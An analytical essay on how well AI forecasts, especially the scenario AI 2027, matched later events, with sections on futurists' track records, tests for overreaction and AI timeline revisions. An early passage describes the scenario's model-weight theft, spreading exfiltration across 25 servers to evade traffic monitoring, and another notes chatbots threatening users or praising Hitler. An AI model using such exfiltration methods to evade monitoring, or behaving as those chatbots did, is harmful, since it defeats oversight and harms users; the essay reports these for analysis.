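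The most technical scene in AI 2027 is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the file of weights can run the model. In the story, a spy or a coerced employee with an administrator's password opens 25 servers. Each sends out 4% of the file, slowly enough to avoid a noticeable jump in network traffic, and the operation takes less than two hours. AI 2027 draws on a 2024 RAND report that sorts defenses by the attackers they can stop. Kokotajlo had also asked security experts at the major labs, who told him, according to Rodriguez, "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP already", meaning the Chinese Communist Party. Their comments don't prove that the labs have been penetrated, but they are a better basis for the plot than news coverage.

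In January 2025, newspapers reported that OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the answers of OpenAI's models. Copying a model this way is easier than stealing its weights, because it requires only an account and many questions, but the copy is less complete. The Chinese planners in AI 2027 never consider this method.

In the White House scenes, the president listens to advisers from the technology industry, who say that nationalizing OpenBrain would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". This sounds like early 2025, when technology executives had prominent seats at Trump's inauguration. The reasoning for these scenes depends less on the news of the time. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why any president would grasp what was happening. Kokotajlo answered that the company would deliberately frighten him with demonstrations. If it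 hid its progress and a whistleblower exposed it, the president might take over the company, but if he had seen the demonstrations, he might cut red tape and hold back its competitors.

A few details of AI 2027 were soon out of date. OpenBrain presents its model to the US AI Safety Institute in February 2027, but the government dropped "safety" from the institute's name two months after publication. In the scenario, the Defense Department quietly hires OpenBrain in late 2026. The real department publicly announced a $200 million contract with OpenAI in June 2025. The employee who leaks a memo to the New York Times may be based on Kokotajlo's own experience. He left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, and appeared in the Times that June.

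### Behind schedule, or five months ahead

*AI 2027* attached numbers to its story, which made it possible to measure how fast the real world was following it. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each measured forecast a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, these forecasts were at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the other forecasts, such as agents that impress people in demonstrations and then bungle ordinary errands, seemed to be on time. A preliminary update in July raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

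The average hides a wide spread:

- On a standard test of fixing software problems, the authors expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, but the authors doubted that anyone had done a training run much larger than the biggest one of early 2025.
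- Time horizons were at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The authors graded their own work, and the total depends on how they grouped the forecasts. Averaging the individual forecasts gives 75% instead of 65%, and the median is 84%. It is somewhat reassuring that they chose the least flattering of these figures as their headline.

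The speedup from AI doing AI research, which matters most because everything dramatic in the story follows from it, was also behind in February. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it had moved ahead. METR had examined Anthropic's internal work and estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8), which put Anthropic five months ahead of OpenBrain. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had given so large a speedup by November a chance of under 4%.

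METR's estimate is much less precise than "five months" suggests. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the same arithmetic gives AI a multiplier of about 1.2. OpenBrain's multiplier in early 2026 is about 1.25, because AI speeds up its algorithmic progress by 50% and algorithms account for about half of all progress in the scenario. Anthropic would then be many months behind the scenario. With a speedup of 3, it would be further ahead than claimed.

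Eleven days later the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He looked at the length of real tasks that the models finished 80% of the time. The lengths in *AI 2027* were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. An extrapolation from benchmarks put the best models' time horizon for September 2026 at 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and nine at Google.

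AI 2027 expected real work to be harder than tests because it is messier. It guessed that an AI able to replace the best programmers would need to handle year-long tasks on a benchmark but perhaps only four-month tasks in practice. That allows for a threefold difference, not a hundredfold one. If Naam's comparison is sound, it weakens the inference from test scores to automated research, which the scenario's date relies on.

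Naam's analysis may not be entirely sound. One objection, which he responds to, is that some tasks in the company data may have been impossible. This could matter a lot at an 80% standard. If a fifth of the requests were impossible or too vague for anyone, a model that did everything else perfectly would only just reach 80%, and a few ordinary mistakes would make its time horizon look very short. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam had little Anthropic data, and he complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report.

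So the optimistic and pessimistic measurements come from different companies and measure different things. Thousands of short tasks can speed up research even if the AI can't work unsupervised for a day. But the scenario needs AI that can eventually work unsupervised, and Naam's data bears on that more directly. The revenue figures and METR's report make it hard to argue that nothing important is happening, but "five months ahead" is too confident a summary of one company's uncertain speedup.

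### Proofs and politics

In April 2025 people often complained that AI had never discovered anything. Patel asked Kokotajlo and Alexander why models that had read almost everything had not found a single new connection of the kind that leads to a cure. Alexander replied that people rarely find such connections just by knowing the facts either. Kokotajlo said that hardly anyone had trained a model to look for them.

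That was a good answer, but the story leaves it out. In 2026 AI systems proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. In the scenario's chapters on 2025 to 2027, models only practice on mathematics. The omission is odd because those chapters explain why AI should do well at math. A computer can check the answer, so a model can learn from its own attempts. AI 2027 focuses mainly on coding, which it predicts will start the explosion in AI research, and treats other abilities as things the AI would pick up afterward.

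The authors were too optimistic about chatbots' manners. In their late 2025, chatbots no longer cause incidents as extreme as Bing's threats in 2023. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". (Kokotajlo had worn a shirt quoting the Bing chatbot to the interview with Patel, so he had certainly not forgotten that one.)

Politics shifted earlier than in *AI 2027*. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". By the middle of May 2026, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, officials were reconsidering because of a new model. *AI 2027* had correctly attributed the shift to a demonstration of what a new model could do, but set that demonstration in early 2027 and in private.

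*AI 2027* also predicted that the industry would resist a slowdown until late. In the scenario, the companies that ask for rules to slow OpenBrain in July 2027 are the ones losing to it, and OpenBrain's worried staff argue in private until one of them leaks information. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described open calls for a slowdown from inside the labs. The companies' behavior was mixed. A critic accused OpenAI of working to weaken state proposals for mandatory outside audits, while the company said it was preparing a policy for reporting serious incidents to the public.

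*AI 2027* may have helped bring this about, since Vance read it, but nobody has shown that it changed a decision. The evidence for its influence is weaker than for *WarGames*, where historians have documented President Reagan's question about the film and General Vessey's answer.

Lifland thinks the story has few surprises partly because of a weakness in step-by-step forecasting that also affected Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. An event with a 3% chance each month is never the most likely next step, but it is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more strange events, even though critics would have called each one far-fetched.

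### AI 2040

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors insisted that they were predicting, not recommending. Kokotajlo told Patel that he and his coauthors had many opinions about policy but were saving them for later. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which shouldn't be graded as a forecast because it describes what they think governments should do.

In the scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and to check that the other side is complying. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on making AI safe and spreading control of it widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that labs would have to be more open about their research and that more companies and countries would share the technology. The group calls its method "scenario scrutiny", according to Lawfare. They write out what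 would happen if governments tried a policy, rather than defending it in general terms, so that readers can find the step where it fails.

The timing fits the events of that spring. A deal between Washington and Beijing would have looked hopeless while officials were mocking people who worried about AI, and slightly less hopeless once some of those officials had begun to worry. But this is an inference from dates, and most of the plan is older. In *AI 2027*, diplomats already discuss a treaty, noting that large data centers are hard to hide and that nuclear agreements offer a starting point for inspections. China offers a pause and the Americans refuse. Kokotajlo was also arguing for openness in April 2025. He told Patel that he had once favored secrecy, so that a responsible company could build up a lead and use it to work on safety, but no longer trusted any company to do so.

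The biggest change from AI 2027 is in China's role, from thief to partner. China remained central to the AI Futures Project's work after the panic about DeepSeek's R1 was over, as the country the group most needs to persuade. This suggests that DeepSeek was not the only reason for choosing China as the rival. In November 2026, four months after publishing a plan that runs to 2040, the group called for an industry-wide pause as soon as possible, with the international agreement to follow.

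## What scored forecasts show about following the news

Checking scenarios one at a time can show that an author borrowed from the news. Finding out whether authors who borrow from the news usually forecast worse than those who don't requires grading many forecasts by people who used current trends in different ways. A few people have done this, mostly with predictions about technology in general.

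### Trend followers with good and bad records

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu reviewed the predictions of famous futurists. He took the names from a list on Wikipedia to avoid picking only people whose records he already knew. They all did badly, and for contrast he added a few people he remembered as accurate.

| Forecaster | Method | Luu's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Extends exponential growth to almost everything | 7% |
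| Michio Kaku, physicist | Expects quantum physics, computers and biotechnology to speed each other up | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | Extends existing trends | 10% |
| John Naisbitt, *Megatrends* (1982) | Finds trends in newspaper coverage | Too vague to score |
| Alvin Toffler, *Future Shock* (1970) | Extends rapid recent growth | Mostly too vague to score |
| Gerard O'Neill, *2081* (1981) | Bets on what earlier futurists underrated | About 0%, from few predictions |
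| Steve Yegge, programmer | Looks for trends in a year's technical reading | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | Bets against other people's bold claims | 100% of 23 bets |

Kurzweil, Dixon and Yegge all extended existing trends, and they scored 7%, 10% and 50% respectively, so following trends can't be the whole reason that most of these forecasts failed. Luu thinks the difference was how well each person understood the subject. Dixon correctly saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread quickly, but didn't notice that they would make the extra lines pointless. Yegge also followed the news, but in his own profession, where he could tell which parts mattered.

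The comparison probably makes Yegge look too good, because Luu chose him for already seeming accurate and he made only nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years. Luu replies that the futurists' short-range predictions were nowhere near 50% accurate either. Caplan's perfect record is even less useful to someone writing about AI risk, because under his method he never predicts a big change until it is almost certain. He was also lucky at least once. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020, and Britain left at the end of that month.

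Naisbitt followed the news more literally than anyone else on the list. He argued that because a newspaper's space is fixed, one subject gains room only when another loses it, and that these shifts reveal what is changing in society. Luu objects that newspapers can print more or less news and that editors can change their minds about what to print. Newspapers' preference for dramatic deaths may also distort the results, but less so if the preference is steady, because Naisbitt was looking for changes in coverage.

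Luu found only one concrete prediction in the part of *Megatrends* that he read, and it was wrong. But he ranked Naisbitt's general picture of the future above almost every other futurist's, and thought the chapter on the move from an industrial to an information society was quite good. That move had been under way for decades, so it was fairly safe to predict. Naisbitt's record suggests that newspapers can help a forecaster notice a slow change, but it gives little idea of how accurate the method is.

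Toffler's record is the best support in the review for distrusting recent trends because, in Luu's reading, he tended to call a trend important just before it stopped. *Future Shock* argues that change is accelerating so fast that people will be unable to cope. Its examples include travel speed, which rose from 100 miles per hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938 and 800 by 1958, with astronauts soon reaching 18,000. It also cites economic output, which was doubling every 15 years. But airline passengers today fly no faster than in 1970, and growth in rich countries slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis.

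This may have been more than bad luck. A trend attracts the most attention when it is moving fastest, and it then has more room to slow down than to speed up, so an author who chooses the most striking trends of the moment will tend to choose some that are about to fade. This is only an impression from one book, though, because Luu didn't count how many of Toffler's trends stopped and how many continued.

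To avoid such mistakes, O'Neill studied earlier futurists and concluded that they had overestimated social and political change and underestimated technological change, especially how soon spaceflight would come. He therefore predicted major advances in space, with satellites beaming energy to Earth by 2000, many space colonies by about 2010, and interstellar probes by 2025. Every prediction of his that Luu could check was wrong.

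Luu describes this method as trying to buy low and sell high, but O'Neill was probably not betting against the news. *2081* came out 12 years after the first moon landing and in the same year as the first space shuttle flight. O'Neill corrected his predecessors' error by assuming that the last big surprise would keep happening, which is also a kind of recency anchoring. His next book, *The Technology Edge* (1983), was about how the United States could avoid losing to Japan, a worry that Feigenbaum and McCorduck also wrote about that year.

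### Strict and lenient graders

Kurzweil's 7% is far below the 86% that admirers often credit him with. The higher figure comes from Peter Diamandis, who cofounded Singularity University with him. Diamandis counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and found that only 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate had come true.

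Much of the gap comes from how strictly Luu grades. He takes each prediction exactly as written, so every part of it must be right. Kurzweil said that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized ones were in use. He also marked wrong a prediction that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019, although neural networks clearly were. A more lenient grader would give partial credit for both, but would probably still arrive at a score far below 86%. Some of the correct predictions were very safe, such as that there would be no global economic collapse by 2019.

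Kurzweil relied on long trends but exaggerated them, so his wrong predictions don't look like overreactions to headlines. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year annually. The actual increase was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, also from 2022, Holden Karnofsky takes a more favorable view of long-range forecasting. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Skeptics answered that people who predict the distant future are usually hopeless at it. To check, he asked a small firm called Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Arb used only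 their nonfiction. Because they were famous for their stories, their fame shouldn't have depended much on whether these predictions came true.

In about eight weeks, Arb searched 475 files, covering about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and graded hundreds of predictions, most of them looking at least 30 years ahead. Leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read books, and that ground vehicles would increasingly float a foot or two above the road. Leech (2022) concluded in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* that the three weren't great but weren't terrible either. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, thought Clarke was fairly solid, and called Heinlein unserious.

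Luu argues that near misses should count as misses, and that Arb gave full marks to statements Luu wouldn't call predictions. One "unambiguously right" entry is a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sports. Arb put near misses and ambiguous cases in one category, so the near misses can't be removed separately. Counting the whole category as wrong lowers the scores to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. Luu accepts that these are still far above the professional futurists' scores. His more serious complaint is that Karnofsky keeps rounding up in favor of his own argument. That seems fair about some of the numbers, but the two also disagree about what counts as good forecasting. Karnofsky thinks a forecaster who is right about half the time on hard questions is worth listening to, while Luu wants to know whether the forecaster understood why those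 predictions were right.

### On the trend and beyond it

Arb's data allow a rough comparison between predictions that followed a trend and those that went further. Its graders rated each prediction's difficulty on the five-point scale that Spicer later used for Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. A 3 means speculative but on trend, and a 4 means above the trend or oddly detailed. Karnofsky's tables give the results for all predictions and for those rated 4 or 5, so subtracting the second from the first gives the results for those rated 3 or lower.

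| Author | On trend or easier (1–3) | Beyond the trend (4–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 13 of 31 right (42%) | 10 of 21 right (48%) |
| Clarke | 115 of 253 right (45%) | 14 of 24 right (58%) |
| Heinlein | 18 of 43 right (42%) | 1 of 17 right (6%) |
| All three | 146 of 327 right (45%) | 25 of 62 right (40%) |

Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were about equally accurate when they stayed close to a trend. When they went beyond it, Asimov and Clarke did slightly better than usual and Heinlein did terribly, so neither approach was clearly better. The difficulty ratings aren't fully reliable, because graders who know that a prediction came true may find it more prescient, or more obvious, than people would have at the time.

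*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, got similar grades. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each one from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that about 45% got an average rating of 2 or better.

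The best-rated predictions included business computers everywhere and satellites broadcasting directly to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and cheap missile defense. Both groups included technologies that were in the news in the 1960s, so news coverage guaranteed neither success nor failure. The first commercial communications satellite went up in 1965, the United States was testing nuclear explosions for digging canals and harbors, and in September 1967 the government announced a missile defense system.

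Kahn and Wiener's larger fault was overconfidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. That may have been loose wording, but they also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept odds of up to five to one. Muehlhauser points out that those odds imply a probability of up to 83%, so they must have thought the first list likelier than that. He also notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 items, so we can't tell whether an informed reader of the time would have scored better or worse than 45%.

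### Underestimating AI

Most recent AI forecasts have underestimated progress, the opposite of Toffler's error. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than expected on three standard tests, and that superforecasters underestimated AI progress most. The full study, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about everything.

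Three years later, Todd (2026) found much the same pattern in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and experts had underestimated it less. Many of the forecasts came from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveys all three groups every month.

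Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had joined the panel himself, included his own mistakes:

- He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most people's forecasts, but AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.
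- Most forecasters expected AI to handle tasks of about three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. It did so in April.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. They had reached $100 billion by July.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

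Todd's explanation for his errors implies that he gave the newest evidence too little weight, which is the opposite of recency anchoring. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last or return to the older, slower trend. He often put his forecasts about halfway between the two, but the faster pace continued. He also misjudged how test scores grow. He now thinks that if a model's score doubles from 2% to 4%, similar progress would take it from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%.

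Todd's hedging was reasonable. If two trends seem equally likely, a forecast halfway between them is sensible, even though it will probably be wrong. Toffler trusted a fast recent trend that then stopped, while Todd hedged against one that continued. A rule to always discount the latest news would have improved Toffler's forecasts but made Todd's worse.

The forecasts in Todd's comparison also aren't independent. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts for math, programming and revenue will all be too low together, so a dozen misses may reflect a single surprise. His article came out less than three weeks after OpenAI released its solutions to hundreds of open math problems, when underestimating AI looked especially foolish. The test scores would have been the same in a month with less AI news, but the overall verdict might have been milder. The verdict also applies mainly to what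 AI can do, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by then.

Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record. Of five prominent predictions it had settled by September, four had failed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a tiny and biased sample, but the two findings are compatible, since a prediction that comes true a year late still fails if it is graded by its deadline.

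Lifland and Kokotajlo found that *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, though not on revenue. It put the top company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

### Why the scores can't settle it

The annual State of AI Report, written by people who follow AI news for a living, graded 69 of its own predictions for the year ahead and counted 33 as hits, or 48%. That is almost the same as Clarke's score for predictions looking 30 years or more ahead. The scores are probably similar because people who publish predictions avoid both the obvious and the absurd, which leaves claims with roughly even odds, and not because one year is as hard to predict as 30. If so, a hit rate depends on which claims a forecaster chooses to make as well as on the forecaster's skill.

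Scores also depend on who does the grading. Albright's eight experts differed greatly in how many of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts they thought had come true. Yegge gave himself a lower score than Luu did, while another futurist gave himself 5 out of 10 and most online commenters gave him 0. Naisbitt and Toffler might tell us the most about following the news, but most of what they wrote is too vague to grade.

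None of these comparisons randomly assigned forecasters to follow or ignore the news. The people who followed trends also differed in what they knew, which subjects they chose and how far ahead they looked. Yegge read the technical news and was often right, but he was also a skilled programmer predicting the near future of programming. Separating the effect of his reading from that of his knowledge would require similar programmers to answer the same questions, with half of them cut off from the news for a year.

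## Testing whether forecasters overreact to new events

Forecasters overreact when they revise a forecast further than the new evidence warrants. A hit rate measures only how often they were right, so economists test for overreaction by looking at the revisions. If a forecast has moved too far, it tends to move back later.

### Revisions and errors

Suppose an analyst expects a company to sell $100 million of goods, then hears good news and raises the forecast to $120 million. The company sells $110 million. The revision was +$20 million, and the error (the outcome minus the forecast) was −$10 million. One such case doesn't show overreaction, but if sales usually fall short of the forecast after upward revisions and exceed it after downward ones, the analyst is reacting too strongly.

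To test for overreaction, economists collect many forecasts and fit a straight line, error = *a* + *b* × revision. If the slope *b* is −0.5, then on average half of each revision was unwarranted. A positive slope means underreaction, in which forecasts move in the right direction but not far enough. The ideal slope is zero, because forecasters know how much they revised and could have corrected for any error the revision predicted.

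Careless mistakes can look like overreaction in this test. The forecast is part of both the revision and the error, so a mistake that makes the forecast ten too high adds ten to the revision and subtracts ten from the error. Enough of these mistakes will make the slope negative even if nobody has overreacted.

### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test for forecasts stated as probabilities. The test is based on the idea that people who keep changing their forecasts should, on average, be becoming more certain.

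If *p* is the probability someone gives an event, then *p*(1 − *p*) measures their uncertainty. It is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%, and zero when the person is certain either way. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. Squaring makes one big jump count for more than the same change made in small steps. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

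If the probability goes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)], which simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). Rational forecasters can't expect their next revision to go in a particular direction, because anyone who expects to say 80% tomorrow should say 80% today. The expected value of *q* is therefore *p*, and the expression averages zero. If it averages more than zero, the forecaster tends to move back toward 50% after taking a more confident position.

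Here is the calculation for someone who says 50%, then 70%, 40% and 60%:

| Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | – | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The movement is 0.17, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.01. This gap proves very little, because even for a rational forecaster, the two quantities are equal only on average. For example, a rational observer forecasting whether two coin tosses will both land heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to zero, and the total movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a total of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, but the half of observers who see heads first will seem to have moved too much.

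For a forecast that starts at 50% and runs until the outcome is clear, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person's movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. They think the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. The series above would have a total movement of 0.33 if the event happened and 0.53 if it didn't, so it would pass easily. They therefore pool many series and suggest using their main test only when the total movement is at least 3. A rational series that starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25, so reaching 3 takes about a dozen questions.

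In a forecasting project that ran from 2011 to 2014, 3,408 volunteers gave 593,218 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events. Movement in their forecasts was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. For sports events on Betfair, a betting exchange, the two measures were nearly equal. The forecasters' excess movement could come from giving too much weight to news or too little to what they already believed.

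### Which news people overreact to

The amount of overreaction depends on how long the effects of a change last. In *Overreaction in Expectations* (2023), Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues showed people a series of numbers and asked them to predict the next ones. Each number equaled the previous one multiplied by a fixed "persistence", plus a random amount. The best guess for the next number is the latest one when persistence is 1, and the long-run average, which was zero, when persistence is 0.

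In an earlier version of the paper (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2021), the 207 participants in the main experiment saw 40 past numbers and then made forecasts for 40 rounds. When persistence, the share of each number expected to carry over to the next, was 1, they responded to the latest number almost perfectly. When it was 0.6, they acted as if it were 0.85, and when it was 0, as if it were 0.45. With zero persistence, a jump to 40 therefore raised the average forecast to about 18, when it should have stayed at zero. Telling MIT students the general formula behind the numbers made no difference. Overreaction was also stronger for forecasts further ahead, so people writing about the next decade may be especially prone to it.

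Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, found the same mistake when they gave the task to Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The slope of its errors on its revisions was −0.46 when persistence was 0 and rose steadily to −0.26 when persistence was 1. People had responded almost perfectly at a persistence of 1, so part of the model's negative slope there may be noise in its answers. Further training on correct forecasts brought the slopes close to zero.

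Outside the laboratory, forecasters often underreact. Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar (2022), in *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes*, examined 63,601 forecasts of companies' sales. After small and medium revisions, sales tended to move further in the same direction than analysts had forecast, so the analysts had underreacted. After very large revisions, sales tended to move less than forecast, so they had overreacted. The researchers attribute this to analysts applying roughly the same rule to every sales figure, even though extreme figures usually have temporary causes. The rule works tolerably well overall, but it leads analysts to adjust too little to ordinary news and too much to extreme news. Some of the underreaction may also come from using the analysts' combined forecast, which moves slowly if news reaches them at different times.

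*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) finds that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. This can be reconciled with the sales data, because an extreme event can be weak evidence. A freakish quarter is a poor guide to a company's next year, just as one spectacular cyberattack may be a poor guide to the next decade of cyberattacks. If people judge news by its size rather than its reliability, they will overreact to startling one-off events and underreact to dull, steady trends. This would help explain why Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts did well on computing power and badly on the political mood.

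The laboratory evidence is cleaner than the evidence from companies, but the task was less like scenario writing. Participants were paid a few dollars to forecast numbers with no real-world context, in sessions of about 18 minutes. Someone who spends months on an AI scenario can look into why a number jumped.

### Adding the news

Nobody can easily cut a group of human forecasters off from the news for a year, but with a language model the experiment is simple. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 yes-or-no questions about events in 2025, after the models' training had ended. The models answered once without help and once with up to ten news excerpts from before each question was posted. These are the averages across the four models:

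| Topic | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Overall accuracy fell slightly, from about 64% to 62%. Each topic had only 25 questions, so a ten-point drop means a model got just two or three more wrong, which makes the individual rows weak evidence. The models also gave confidence figures, but these seem inconsistent, sometimes representing the probability of a yes and sometimes the confidence in a no.

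The individual mistakes show how news misled the models. One model was asked whether the S&P 500 stock index would be above 6,050 on June 13. Without news, it answered no, partly because few trading days were left. After reading that the index was "flirting with 6000", it answered yes and was wrong. Another model correctly doubted that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, but it treated speculation as policy and changed its answer after reading headlines that they were likely to. A third was asked about applications to a program called MATS and, after reading the news excerpts, took this to be the Mid-America Trucking Show.

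Other models may underreact to news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, paired 203 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with 1,613 news items and found that small language models revised their forecasts less than the site's human forecasters did. The study compared the models with people rather than with outcomes, so if the people overreacted, the models' smaller revisions were partly justified.

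### Eight years of AI timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Kokotajlo's timelines are the best documented, thanks to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and the group's later updates. Each date below is his median, meaning he gave even odds that AI would reach the stated level before or after it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work people can.

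| When | Median | Event | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Machines match human intelligence | None recorded |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Same | None recorded |
| November 2020 | 2030 | **Changed:** a "point of no return" | None recorded, but GPT-3 came out that year |
| August 2021 | 2029 | **Changed:** AGI | None recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI | None recorded, but he had joined OpenAI that year |
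| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI | Lifland and a colleague's argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work, and slowing gains from basic training |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI | A talk with another forecaster, in the month GPT-5 came out |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | AGI | Events were moving more slowly than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | **Made precise:** AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | None recorded, but the group had just built a new forecasting model |
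| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Same | Faster growth in time horizons, and new models including Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | End of 2028 | **Changed:** AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers | New methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers |
| November 2026 | 2027 | Same | METR's report on Anthropic |

The first two dates in the table are AI Futures Project's later rough guesses at the medians implied by Kokotajlo's forecasts. He had put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020, so a rise of ten percentage points appears as a move of 20 years. The 2030 date is for the point of no return, after which people could no longer prevent a disaster. That point might come well before AGI, so the drop from 2050 to 2030 is partly due to forecasting a different event. But by August 2021 his median for AGI itself was 2029,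 so most of the drop was a real change in his AGI forecast.

The dates for 2026 need similar care. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) said only that the April median had moved about a year and a half earlier. Part of the change in August, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), comes from choosing an easier target, because AI that can replace researchers should arrive before AI that can do everything. The August update also states that the forecasts assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a forecast that allowed for laws, pauses or strikes would be later.

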